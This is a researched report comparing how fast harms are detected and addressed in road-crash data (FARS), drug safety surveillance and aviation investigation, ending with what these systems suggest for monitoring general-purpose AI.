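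A researcher using FARS to find harm from automation would need to know whether a driving system was switched on. The user's manual lists three fields on automation, with codes that begin in 2019: whether the vehicle had any, the highest level it had, and the highest level engaged at the time of the crash. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems.

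These are the right fields, but an analyst can also enter "Not Reported", "Reported as Unknown" or a code meaning that the car had automation but nobody knows whether it was on. The manual's entry for each field refers to a note on the "Removal of Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Data Elements in FARS", so NHTSA appears to have withdrawn the fields, though the manual still lists their codes as current.

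Analysts can fill in a file's fields only with what someone wrote down at the time, and police officers seldom write down anything about automation. Reyes and Roe (2025), in *An Investigation of the Factors Surrounding Crashes and Near-Crashes of ADAS-Equipped Vehicles*, surveyed 66 officers who investigate crashes, in a project for the Iowa and Colorado transport departments. Nearly all said they did not routinely consider driver assistance, which here ranged from blind-spot warnings to Level 2 systems. Some lacked training or the equipment to download data from the car. Others doubted that drivers could tell them anything useful, or thought it unnecessary to ask because the driver is responsible either way.

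The sample is small, and officers who volunteer for a survey about driver assistance are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the typical officer may well pay it even less attention than the respondents do. Interested officers can also make mistakes. Of the nine officers whom Reyes and Roe interviewed, at least six seemed to regard Teslas as autonomous vehicles. An officer who believes that could confidently fill in an automation field incorrectly.

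Officers who looked into driver assistance usually did so because the driver mentioned it or the car was fairly new. In fatal crashes, the driver has often died and can't mention it. Of the 40,901 people killed in 2023 according to the first count, 19,553 were drivers, not including motorcyclists.

One driver in the same study was using a system that controlled both steering and speed. By the driver's account, the system failed to detect that the car was leaving its lane, then overcorrected while the driver tried to regain control of the steering wheel. The car left the road and rolled over. If the driver had died, the police would have found a single overturned car and no witness to how the system had steered, and FARS would probably have recorded a rollover.

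Data recorders in the car could fill this gap, and 15 of the 66 officers had used one to check whether driver assistance was active. But the equipment is expensive, and manufacturers do not all record the same things. Many officers advised against changing the crash form until they could get standard information easily. That seems sensible, since officers would otherwise mostly guess or leave the new box blank.

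The vehicle identification number is only a partial substitute. Driver assistance is often optional, so the make and model don't show whether a particular car had it. The released FARS files also contain only the first 12 of the number's 17 characters, so researchers can't use it to look up one car's software history. None of the three automation fields records a software version.

Claims data from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US also do not show whether partial automation was on during a crash, according to the trade publication Automotive Fleet.

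Police do not test every driver for alcohol, so NHTSA uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results in FARS from features of the crash. Using these estimates, the agency reports that the share of deaths involving a drunk driver fell from 48% in 1982 to 30% in 2023. A similar model for automation would need a large set of crashes in which investigators had established whether the system was on. Without that data, researchers couldn't identify most crashes involving automation in FARS, even if NHTSA published it a year sooner. Since 2021, NHTSA has instead required companies to report such crashes directly.

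### Uses for a slow, complete count

A complete count provides a benchmark. The 2025 estimate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, the self-driving fleet in the earlier example would be involved in about 0.6 deaths in 90 days, so zero deaths in that period would not show that it is safer than ordinary traffic. The benchmark is also lenient for new cars, since it includes deaths involving motorcycles, old vehicles and drunk drivers.

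A national total can't reveal a defect in one software version. By the same numbers, if the fleet were ten times as deadly as ordinary traffic, it would kill about six people in 90 days. An estimated 9,410 people died on US roads in the last quarter of 2025, so six more would add 0.06%. NHTSA revised its nine-month estimate for 2025 by 135 deaths. Even if the total were exact and available the next day, nobody could distinguish six extra deaths from ordinary variation.

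Over longer periods, the count is a good check on bold claims. The U.S. Department of Transportation's headline announcing the 2025 estimate described traffic deaths as "Record-Low", but NHTSA's own table lists fewer deaths in 2014, 2015 and 2019 than it estimated for 2025, and a lower death rate in 2014. Changing definitions make long comparisons harder. Since 2022, FARS has classed people on motorised bicycles as cyclists instead of motorcyclists. NHTSA has also changed how it classifies vehicles, so figures for cars and light trucks from 2020 onwards are not comparable with earlier ones.

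The count is also complete only for deaths. NHTSA estimates injuries from a sample of police reports at 60 sites and warns that differences between years may come from the sampling. A fault that injured many people but killed few would be even harder to find.

FARS may be most useful for automation as a check on what companies report. It records each crash's coordinates and its time to the minute, so a researcher could look for a matching entry for every fatal crash a company discloses. A fatal crash that a company left out should still be in FARS, but the researcher would need another clue, such as a local news story, to find it among the 37,654 fatal crashes in 2023.

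## Studies of how long drug safety warnings take

Deaths caused by medicines are harder to identify than deaths caused by crashes. Police can usually see that a crash killed someone, even if they can't tell whether software was driving. But when a 70-year-old patient has a heart attack, her tablets may or may not have caused it. Because of this, no agency can count deaths from drugs the way NHTSA counts deaths on roads, so drug regulators collect reports of suspected harm and then test whether the drug caused it.

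Trials before approval leave many harms undetected. Most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 people with no cases of liver failure is still compatible with a rate as high as three in 1,000.

### From a report to the database

Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, US drug companies must report a reaction within 15 days only if it is both serious and unexpected. "Unexpected" means that the label does not mention the reaction or mentions only something milder. If the label warns only of hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, for example, the company has 15 days. It can send all other reports in batches, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Because it has another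 30 days to file each quarterly batch and 60 days to file each annual one, it can lawfully hold a report of a serious but listed reaction for about four months in the early years and 14 months later on.

In the six-drug study described earlier, Hashiguchi and colleagues found that listed reactions reached the FDA sooner than unlisted ones, even though companies had more time to report the listed ones. Doctors' ability to recognise a reaction probably affects the total delay more than the company's deadline does.

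The reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which held 32.8 million reports in March 2026 and has received more than two million a year since 2018, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026). Many reports are incomplete, and 38.5% don't give the patient's age. The database also has no reliable count of how many people take each drug. The arthritis drug Humira has the most reports, at 662,612, but Lakhan warns against using such totals to rank drugs by danger, because they also depend on how many people take a drug and how long it has been on sale.

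In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a platform that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. This could help outside researchers spot a pattern sooner. It probably helps the agency's own reviewers less, since they already had more current data than the public, according to the agency's guide to best practices (FDA, 2024).

### Finding a signal in a two-by-two table

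With two million reports a year, reviewers need help deciding where to look. Disproportionality analysis compares the mix of reactions reported for one drug with the mix for all the others. The proportional reporting ratio, introduced earlier with the invented sleeping tablet, is one version. The full calculation starts from four numbers:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | Total |
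|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping tablet | 6 | 294 | 300 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

These numbers give the ratio of 4 calculated earlier (2% ÷ 0.5%). If the tablet had the same mix of reactions as other drugs, the analyst would expect about 1.5 reports of liver failure, but there were six. A chi-squared test, the usual way to check whether a gap like this could be due to chance, gives a value of 13.5. Hashiguchi and colleagues required a value above 4, so the tablet qualifies as a signal.

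A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, divides the product of one diagonal by the product of the other: (6 × 199,000) ÷ (294 × 1,000) = 4.06. The lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is 1.8, which is above 1, so this test also gives a signal.

Both ratios depend on what else people report. Suppose a newspaper says that the tablet causes nightmares, and 500 users then report bad dreams. Liver failure now makes up six of 800 reports, or 0.75%, and the proportional reporting ratio falls to 1.5. This is below the usual threshold of 2, so the signal disappears even though the tablet is as dangerous as before.

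The choice of statistic can also change the date of detection by months. For pancreatitis with exenatide, the reporting odds ratio gave a signal about nine months before the proportional reporting ratio did. The FDA published its first advisory in October 2007, before any of the three statistics in the study gave a signal. Reviewers most likely relied on individual case reports, and the publicity may then have prompted the additional reports that raised the statistics to their signal thresholds.

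### Time limits for reviewing a signal

FDA staff should generally decide within 45 days whether a safety signal deserves a full evaluation, according to the agency's internal manual *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020). They then have six months to evaluate an "important potential risk" and 12 months to evaluate a lesser one, with up to six more if they are waiting for something such as data from the manufacturer. In an emergency, where people have died and prompt action could save others, the agency's leaders set the timetable. When the FDA tells a company to change a label, the company has 30 days to submit new wording or a rebuttal, according to another manual (FDA, 2019).

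These limits add up to about 8.5 months for an important risk and 20.5 months for a lesser one with a full extension. Any dispute over the wording adds more time.

Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Systems and Processes to Support Evaluation of Postmarket Safety Signals* (2022), which the FDA commissioned, found that most of the signals it examined from the manual's first year met the time limits. But some staff delayed opening a signal in the tracking system to give themselves more time for preliminary work, and others opened it only when their review was ready to file, so the recorded times are shorter than the real ones.

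### Years from approval to warning

These time limits do not cover the period before anyone notices a pattern, which can be much longer. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) measured the time from approval to the first safety event for the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the drugs until February 2017 and counted three kinds of event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or an FDA safety communication. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one event. For those drugs, the median time was 4.2 years, and the middle half took between 2.5 and six years.

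That figure measures time from approval rather than from the first harm, so it is neither a detection latency nor a response time. A drug that damages the heart only after three years of daily use, and gets an FDA warning a year after the first patients fall ill, would be recorded as four years. So would a drug that injures people in its first week without anyone noticing for four years. Slow early sales would also lengthen the interval. The median excludes the other 151 drugs, some of which may be causing harm that nobody has recognised.

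The measured delay depends heavily on which events a study counts. In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) studied 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999. They estimated that half of the boxed warnings and withdrawals took seven years to appear, but half of the withdrawals took two. The difference between their seven years and the other study's 4.2 does not show that the FDA got faster, because Lasser and colleagues followed some drugs for 25 years, which left more time for late warnings, and did not count safety communications.

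*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* uses a broad definition of safety action that includes ordinary label warnings. Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on limited evidence, 36 had at least one safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 expanded the agency's surveillance of drugs on the market and its power to require further studies. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) compared drugs approved before and after 25 March 2008. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 had a safety action by the end of 2024. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, the researchers estimated a time ratio of 0.40, meaning that the time to a first safety action was 40% as long for newer drugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15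 to 1.07, or from a time 85% shorter to one 7% longer, so the study doesn't establish that the Act sped up safety actions, but a large improvement remains possible.

Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 14.4% of the newer drugs and 20.7% of the older ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on in that time, the median wait was 1.8 years for the newer drugs and 3.1 years for the older ones, a statistically significant difference.

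Some of that fall may not reflect faster detection. If the FDA had acted on the newer drugs at the old rate, there would have been about 82 early actions instead of 57. If the 25 missing actions would all have been slow, their absence alone would lower the median to roughly 2.4 years, which accounts for about half of the drop. That is the most extreme case, so some of the improvement is probably real.

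Doernberg and colleagues also found that, among drugs approved after October 2013, those for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach a first action (interval 2.4 to 28). This may be because a pattern takes longer to emerge when few people take the drug. Regulators may also tolerate more risk when patients have no alternative.

### After the agency has noticed

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (*BMJ*, 2022) measures delay from a later starting point. It covers 603 potential signals that the FDA identified from FAERS and published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them. It had resolved 93% of the signals that were at least three years old, but only 41 of the 204 newer ones, so waits of two years or more look common.

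This evidence comes closer to measuring a response time, although a potential signal is only a suspicion. It doesn't show how long patients had been falling ill before the agency noticed. It also covers little of the period since the 2020 timetable took effect, which may have shortened the wait.

Of the 413 resolved signals, 319 led to a label change and 59 to a safety communication or other public notice, and some led to both. A label change works only if doctors read the new warning and prescribe differently, which may take months more.

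### Two vaccines stopped within a year

Regulators can sometimes act much faster. The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, on 31 August 1998. By early July 1999, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and can block it. Babies had received about 1.5 million doses. On 16 July, less than 11 months after licensing, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

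Fifteen reports were about as many as chance alone would produce. Before the vaccine existed, about 51 in every 100,000 infants a year went to hospital with intussusception, which works out to roughly 15 cases in the week after 1.5 million doses (1,500,000 × 0.00051 ÷ 52). But the CDC had reason for concern, because it knew that doctors report only some cases, that most of the reported babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and that a few cases had already appeared in trials. Officials could judge the reports because they knew both the number of doses and the normal rate of the condition.

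The pause of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine came even faster. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021 and joined the CDC in recommending a pause on 13 April, 45 days later. By then, more than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, and the agencies knew of six women, aged 18 to 48, who had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low platelet counts. That was less than one reported case per million doses. When the agencies lifted the pause ten days later, they had confirmed 15 cases of clotting with low platelets among about eight million doses.

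Six cases stood out because the combination is unusual. European regulators had described a similar condition after AstraZeneca's vaccine a few weeks earlier, so American doctors had some idea what to look for. The women's symptoms had also begun within two weeks of an injection on a known date. If the vaccine had instead slightly raised the risk of ordinary heart attacks five years later, the same reporting system would have been almost useless for detecting it.

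### Searching medical records

Heart attacks caused by drugs are hard to detect through FAERS because doctors see so many heart attacks and seldom suspect a drug. Active surveillance doesn't depend on doctors' suspicions. The FDA's Sentinel system, which grew out of the 2007 Act, lets analysts search insurance claims and medical records for everyone who took a drug, whether or not it harmed them. This provides the denominator that FAERS lacks, the number of people who took the drug. The records stay with the insurers and health systems, which run the FDA's query on their own computers and send back summary results.

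So far the FDA seems to have used Sentinel mainly to test suspicions that came from elsewhere. The agency's manual lists a Sentinel analysis as one of the things staff can request after deciding to evaluate a signal. The *BMJ* study found relevant public Sentinel assessments for only four of 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and none of those assessments supported the FDA's action.

For vaccines, the CDC runs a more continuous search called rapid cycle analysis. The search uses the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects vaccination records with medical records at several large healthcare organisations. Analysts choose conditions in advance and check each week whether vaccinated people are developing them more often than expected.

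Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If analysts tested a new batch of data every week, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, a harmless vaccine would have a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year (1 − 0.95^52). Analysts therefore require stronger evidence at each check, which slows detection somewhat. Linked records can also cover too few people to detect the rarest harms. At the rate known when the Johnson & Johnson pause began, a system covering 100,000 of the doses would have recorded an average of 0.09 cases.

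### How soon records could have exposed rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and more than 80 million people took, is the standard test case for such systems. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, give the main dates. European and US regulators approved the drug in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a large trial called VIGOR, in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. At first, the favoured explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The label carried a warning from April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, when another trial showed a higher risk than with a placebo.

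Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used British family doctors' records to see when rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk became visible. One of their two methods, a nested case–control study, compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk of these events than people who had stopped taking the drug more than six months earlier.

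The case-crossover study compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. Patients had been taking the drug in 42% of the periods just before a heart attack and 29% of the earlier ones, which gave an estimated 83% increase in risk. Comparing patients with themselves cancels out fixed differences between people, such as their genes.

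The researchers repeated both analyses using only the data that would have been available after one year, two years and so on. The table shows their results alongside those of a Danish study they cite and an American study, *The Tell-Tale Heart*.

| Records | Method | First visible after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Two Boston hospitals | Total heart attack admissions | 8 months |
| Danish health registers | Case-time-control | 1.5 years |
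| British family doctors | Case-crossover | 2 years |
| British family doctors | Nested case–control | 3 years |
| Danish health registers | Cohort | 3.5 years |

Patadia and colleagues, using seven European databases, found the signal four years earlier than in spontaneous reports.

The Boston result is the least convincing. Admissions in January 2000 were two standard deviations above normal, but one would expect two or three such months by chance in nine years of data. A similar drug, celecoxib, had also come onto the market a year earlier. The excess vanished within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal, which makes a link more plausible, but that evidence was not available in 2000.

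Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the case-crossover method behind the two-year British result can overstate risk when a drug's use is growing. Any patient is then more likely to be taking the drug now than six months ago, so even a harmless drug can appear risky. This may be why the estimated risk was almost fourfold after two years but only 83% higher over the whole period. The Danish study used a case-time-control design, which corrects for the trend by making the same comparison in people who had no heart attack. It still found the link within 18 months, so two years seems a reasonable estimate.

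The estimate also relies on hindsight, because the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A working system would have had to monitor hundreds of drugs for dozens of harms, using stricter thresholds to limit false alarms.

Apart from the Boston study, none of these methods would have been faster than the VIGOR trial, whose results reached the FDA about 13 months after rofecoxib's launch. The longest delay came after that. The warning came 22 months after the trial results, and the withdrawal 51 months after them. Using records to test whether a protective effect of naproxen explained the trial results could have shortened that delay. The British comparisons were between periods on and off rofecoxib, so such an effect could not easily have accounted for their result.

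### Missing reports and false alarms

Spontaneous reports miss most reactions. A systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, about 50 people would have suffered a reaction by the time the third report arrived (3 ÷ 0.06).

Even severe harm often goes unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis strips away large areas of skin and can kill, yet Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes an Australian centre where staff reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary so widely, applying the 94% figure to a new product would be close to guessing.

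Stimulated reporting has been harder to find than one might expect. European regulators put some medicines on an "additional monitoring" list meant to encourage reports. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) examined 11 substances for a year before and after they joined the list. Reports rose gradually, but none of the substances showed an immediate jump. Hashiguchi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that FDA alerts do not affect most reporting. However, joining a list is a much weaker prompt than a scandal in the news, which could still cause a sudden surge in reports.

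In the *BMJ* study, 91 of the 413 resolved signals (22%) led to no regulatory action, which is the nearest figure for false alarms. The true share could be higher, because published research supported the FDA's decision for only 17 of the 57 signals on which the researchers found relevant studies. The agency was either acting on weak evidence or using evidence that outsiders could not see. Eastern Research Group also found that FDA staff closed most new signals during the initial 45-day stage, sometimes because the label already covered the risk or because there was too little information.

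### What carries over to AI

AI companies already have part of what the FDA had to build. When people use a model on a company's servers, the company can record which account used which version and when, and some companies also monitor that use for harm. These records document exposure better than prescription records do, since a prescription record does not show whether the patient took the medicine. The company cannot record or monitor use this way when people download a model and run it themselves.

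Records of the outcome are usually missing for chatbots. The rofecoxib studies were possible because British family doctors record prescriptions and heart attacks in the same patient file. A chatbot company's logs end when the user closes the app, and hospital files seldom record chatbot use. Somebody would have to match the two by name or account, and the logs contain far more intimate material than a list of prescriptions. A company alone can only count signs of harm that appear in the conversations.

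Even with linked records, rapid growth in chatbot use would distort the comparison. Suppose 20% of people used a chatbot in a typical earlier month, 30% use it now, and the chatbot is harmless. A case-crossover study of people who had a mental health crisis this month could still give an odds ratio of about 1.7 ((0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.2/0.8)), close to the 1.83 for rofecoxib. The Danish correction would remove this distortion, but it requires records for people who had no crisis. It would not account for the possibility that people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

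Drug researchers also study a product that stays the same. In the nested case–control study, the estimated increase in risk was 48% with two years of data and 46% with three, but the third year narrowed the margin of error enough to make the result statistically significant. The researchers could pool the three years because a rofecoxib tablet in 2002 contained the same drug as one in 1999. If a company replaces its AI model every two months, three years of records would cover about 18 versions, and an analyst could pool the records only by assuming that every version had the same fault.

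## Aviation accident investigations and confidential reports

Aviation investigators rarely have to ask whether a harm occurred or which product to suspect, because a crash happens at a particular time and place and leaves wreckage. Airliners also stay in service for decades, so a lesson that takes a year to learn can still protect most of the people who will ever fly on that design. Even so, aviation authorities use several channels, which take anywhere from minutes to years.

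### From the first call to the final report

The federal rules in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* require US aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately" after an accident. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Operators must also immediately report certain serious incidents, including in-flight fires, flight-control failures and airliners landing on the wrong runway, so the duty covers some near misses as well as accidents. They must preserve the flight recorders and file a written report within 10 days of an accident.

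Under international rules, the country in charge of an investigation should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months. If it doesn't publish the final report in time, it should issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the airlines' trade association, IATA, summarizes these steps.

Most investigations miss the 12-month deadline. IATA (2023) found that of 214 accidents between 2018 and 2022, 31 (14%) had a final report within a year and 58 had one after one to three years, although the latest accidents had not yet had their full 12 months. *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives a completion rate of 63% for 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023. Travel Extra's *Air safety threatened because half of accidents are not being investigated*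 lists a lack of money, a shortage of skilled staff and fear of prosecution among the reasons.

The NTSB seems to be faster than most, but its main statistic measures the age of open investigations, not how long investigations take to finish. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) gives an average age of 245 days, against a target of 365. If every investigation took equally long and new ones began at a steady rate, the average open investigation would be halfway through, so 245 days would imply a total of about 490.

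Investigators can recommend urgent changes long before they finish an investigation. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board issued urgent recommendations on 7 March, 37 days after the collision, because one helicopter route passed too close to planes using one of the runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. The full investigation took a year and produced 50 recommendations in total. WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) reports that six months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the safety gaps.

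The NTSB can only make recommendations. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issues binding orders called airworthiness directives. It usually publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes an emergency route that skips this step. The agency sends the order directly to the known owners and operators of the aircraft, by fax or letter if necessary, and the order binds each of them on receipt. The FAA then normally publishes it within 30 days, according to FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*. Once officials have decided to act, they therefore don't have to wait for comments or publication.

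### Learning from flights that landed safely

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

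Pilots might hesitate to describe their own mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no such power, runs the confidential reporting system. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Private pilots and cabin crew sent most of the rest. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each accounted for fewer than 300.

Reporters also get partial immunity, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, though it can still find that she broke the rule. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The time limit gives pilots a personal reason to report quickly, whereas the 15-day deadline for drug companies gives no such reason to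 the doctors who see the patients.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they see a hazard, NASA removes details that could identify the reporter and alerts whoever can fix the problem, though it can't order anyone to act. It sends a bulletin if the problem is urgent and a "For Your Information" notice otherwise. After one notice in 2023, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and it planned to correct them by 5 October. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received.

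The system's popularity has strained it. Reports averaged about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and NASA now puts the usual figure above 10,000. Someone has to read every report. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that staff fully processed only 20% of them, contacting the reporter and adding a summary to the public database. The programme's director said at the time that its funding had been flat since 1997. The share of reports fully processed may have changed since then.

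Airlines can also find near misses without waiting for anyone to report them. Flight recorders take measurements on every flight, and many airlines download the data to look for events such as hard landings and unusually steep approaches. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme pools data from many airlines, so analysts can check whether a problem at one airline is common to the others. Monitoring flight data in this way is a form of active surveillance. Analysts can also calculate how often these events occur, because the recorders cover the flights on which nothing went wrong.

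Routine data can show quickly whether a remedy works. The FAA has used AI tools since February 2025 to look for places where helicopters and aeroplanes share busy airspace, according to the industry newsletter PRISM (2026). As part of this work, it lowered the circuit that planes fly around Van Nuys Airport by 200 feet, to keep them clear of planes landing at nearby Burbank. Preliminary results showed fewer cockpit collision warnings, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026. ASRS data contained only six near midair collisions at Burbank in five years, which is probably too few to show an improvement within months.

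Counts of voluntary reports are harder to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation pools reports from business aviation companies. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), the monthly total fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that better weather, safer flying or less willingness to report could explain the drop. *Air Charter Safety Foundation Releases 2026 ASAP Mid-Year Review* (2026) still listed Van Nuys among the main areas for reports of close traffic. Either the lower circuit has not solved the problem or pilots there have become more alert to it.

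### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing designed it to rely on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

| Date | Event | Days since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board | 0 |
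| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency directive | 9 |
| December 2018 | The FAA completes a formal estimate of the risk | At least 33 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board | 132 |
| 12 March 2019 | An FAA engineer drafts a new risk analysis | 134 |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the aircraft | 135 |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts the grounding | 751 |

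There was almost no reporting delay, and the first response took only nine days. The FAA's directive told airlines to give crews instructions for dealing with an unwanted nose-down movement, but it was incomplete. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* points out that the directive did not mention MCAS.

*Why Is This Airplane Still Flying?* (Pasztor and Tangel, 2019) reports that the agency's statistical models also projected a high likelihood of a similar emergency within roughly a year, even under the most optimistic scenario. If "high" means 80%, and the risk is the same every day, the chance of an emergency within 132 days is 1 − 0.2^(132/365), or 44%. Crews can recover from an emergency without crashing, and FAA officials were counting on pilots to do so while Boeing prepared new software, although few crews had trained for the situation.

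The forecast was weakest on this point. The transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA's method for estimating risk lacked measured data on human factors, such as how pilots react when something abnormal happens. Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* adds that the agency's engineers were not all following the same guidance. HSToday reports that the inspector general's recommendations included documenting how the agency makes key decisions, such as grounding a fleet.

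Some of the problems began during the aircraft's approval. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that Boeing mentioned a change to MCAS in briefings to FAA staff but played down its significance. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand the system until after the first crash. They were still learning how it worked while deciding whether the aircraft was safe to keep flying, and much of their information came from Boeing, which wanted to keep it in service.

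After the second crash, officials waited for better data. An engineer's draft of 12 March put the fleet's risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline, but managers did not review it because it lacked detailed flight data (Airliner Watch, *FAA ignored engineers' advice*, 2023). The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day, after other countries had already done so. Officials had some reason to hesitate, because the initial data were hard to compare with those from the Lion Air crash and some early information suggested MCAS might not be responsible (Phelps, *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*). But the agency could have ended a mistaken grounding within days, and it already had one earlier crash and a forecast of another emergency to consider.

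The grounding lasted 20 months. Before it ended, the FAA approved Boeing's instructions for modifying the aircraft and set new minimum training for pilots, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. The NTSB did not publish its final report until 24 June 2025, when it concluded that four bolts had been missing since Boeing delivered the aircraft.

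Several differences from 2018 probably made the decision easier. The hole was plainly visible, and people could recognize the failure without understanding software. Mechanics could inspect each aircraft and return the sound ones to service, so there was a clear way to end the grounding. The aircraft had landed in the United States with its crew alive. FAA officials had also spent years answering for their delay in 2019, though two cases are too few to show how much that mattered.

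Detection was slower than the response. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise the workers who removed and refitted parts, and found that FAA audits had failed to make the company fix repeated problems with that process. The missing bolts went unnoticed for about two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft, and the faulty process behind them had gone on much longer. Investigators also had no cockpit voice recording of the accident because newer audio had overwritten it. Eleven months after the accident, senior FAA officials were still meeting Boeing every week to check its progress, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

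### Whether AI can copy aviation

Aviation is a popular model for AI oversight. Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a non-regulatory agency. Dixon and Frase, writing for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. But aviation's system relies on conditions that general-purpose AI only partly meets.

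| Condition in aviation | Does general-purpose AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| A limited number of operators, who usually know when something has gone wrong | Partly. A few companies run the leading models, but much of the harm happens out of their sight |
| Flight recorders | Partly. Companies can log use on their own servers, but not use of models that people download |
| Licensed staff | No. People can build or use a model without a licence |
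| An independent investigator | No. AI has no established counterpart to the NTSB |
| Designs that stay in service for decades | No. Companies may replace a model within weeks |

Wei and Heim compare the spread of AI harms to that of pesticide harms, not aircraft accidents. Pesticides can hurt farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crop, so information about the harm reaches US agencies through poison centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments. A chatbot's harms may be at least as scattered. A hospital might know about one, a bank about another and a school about a third, without any of them telling the developer.

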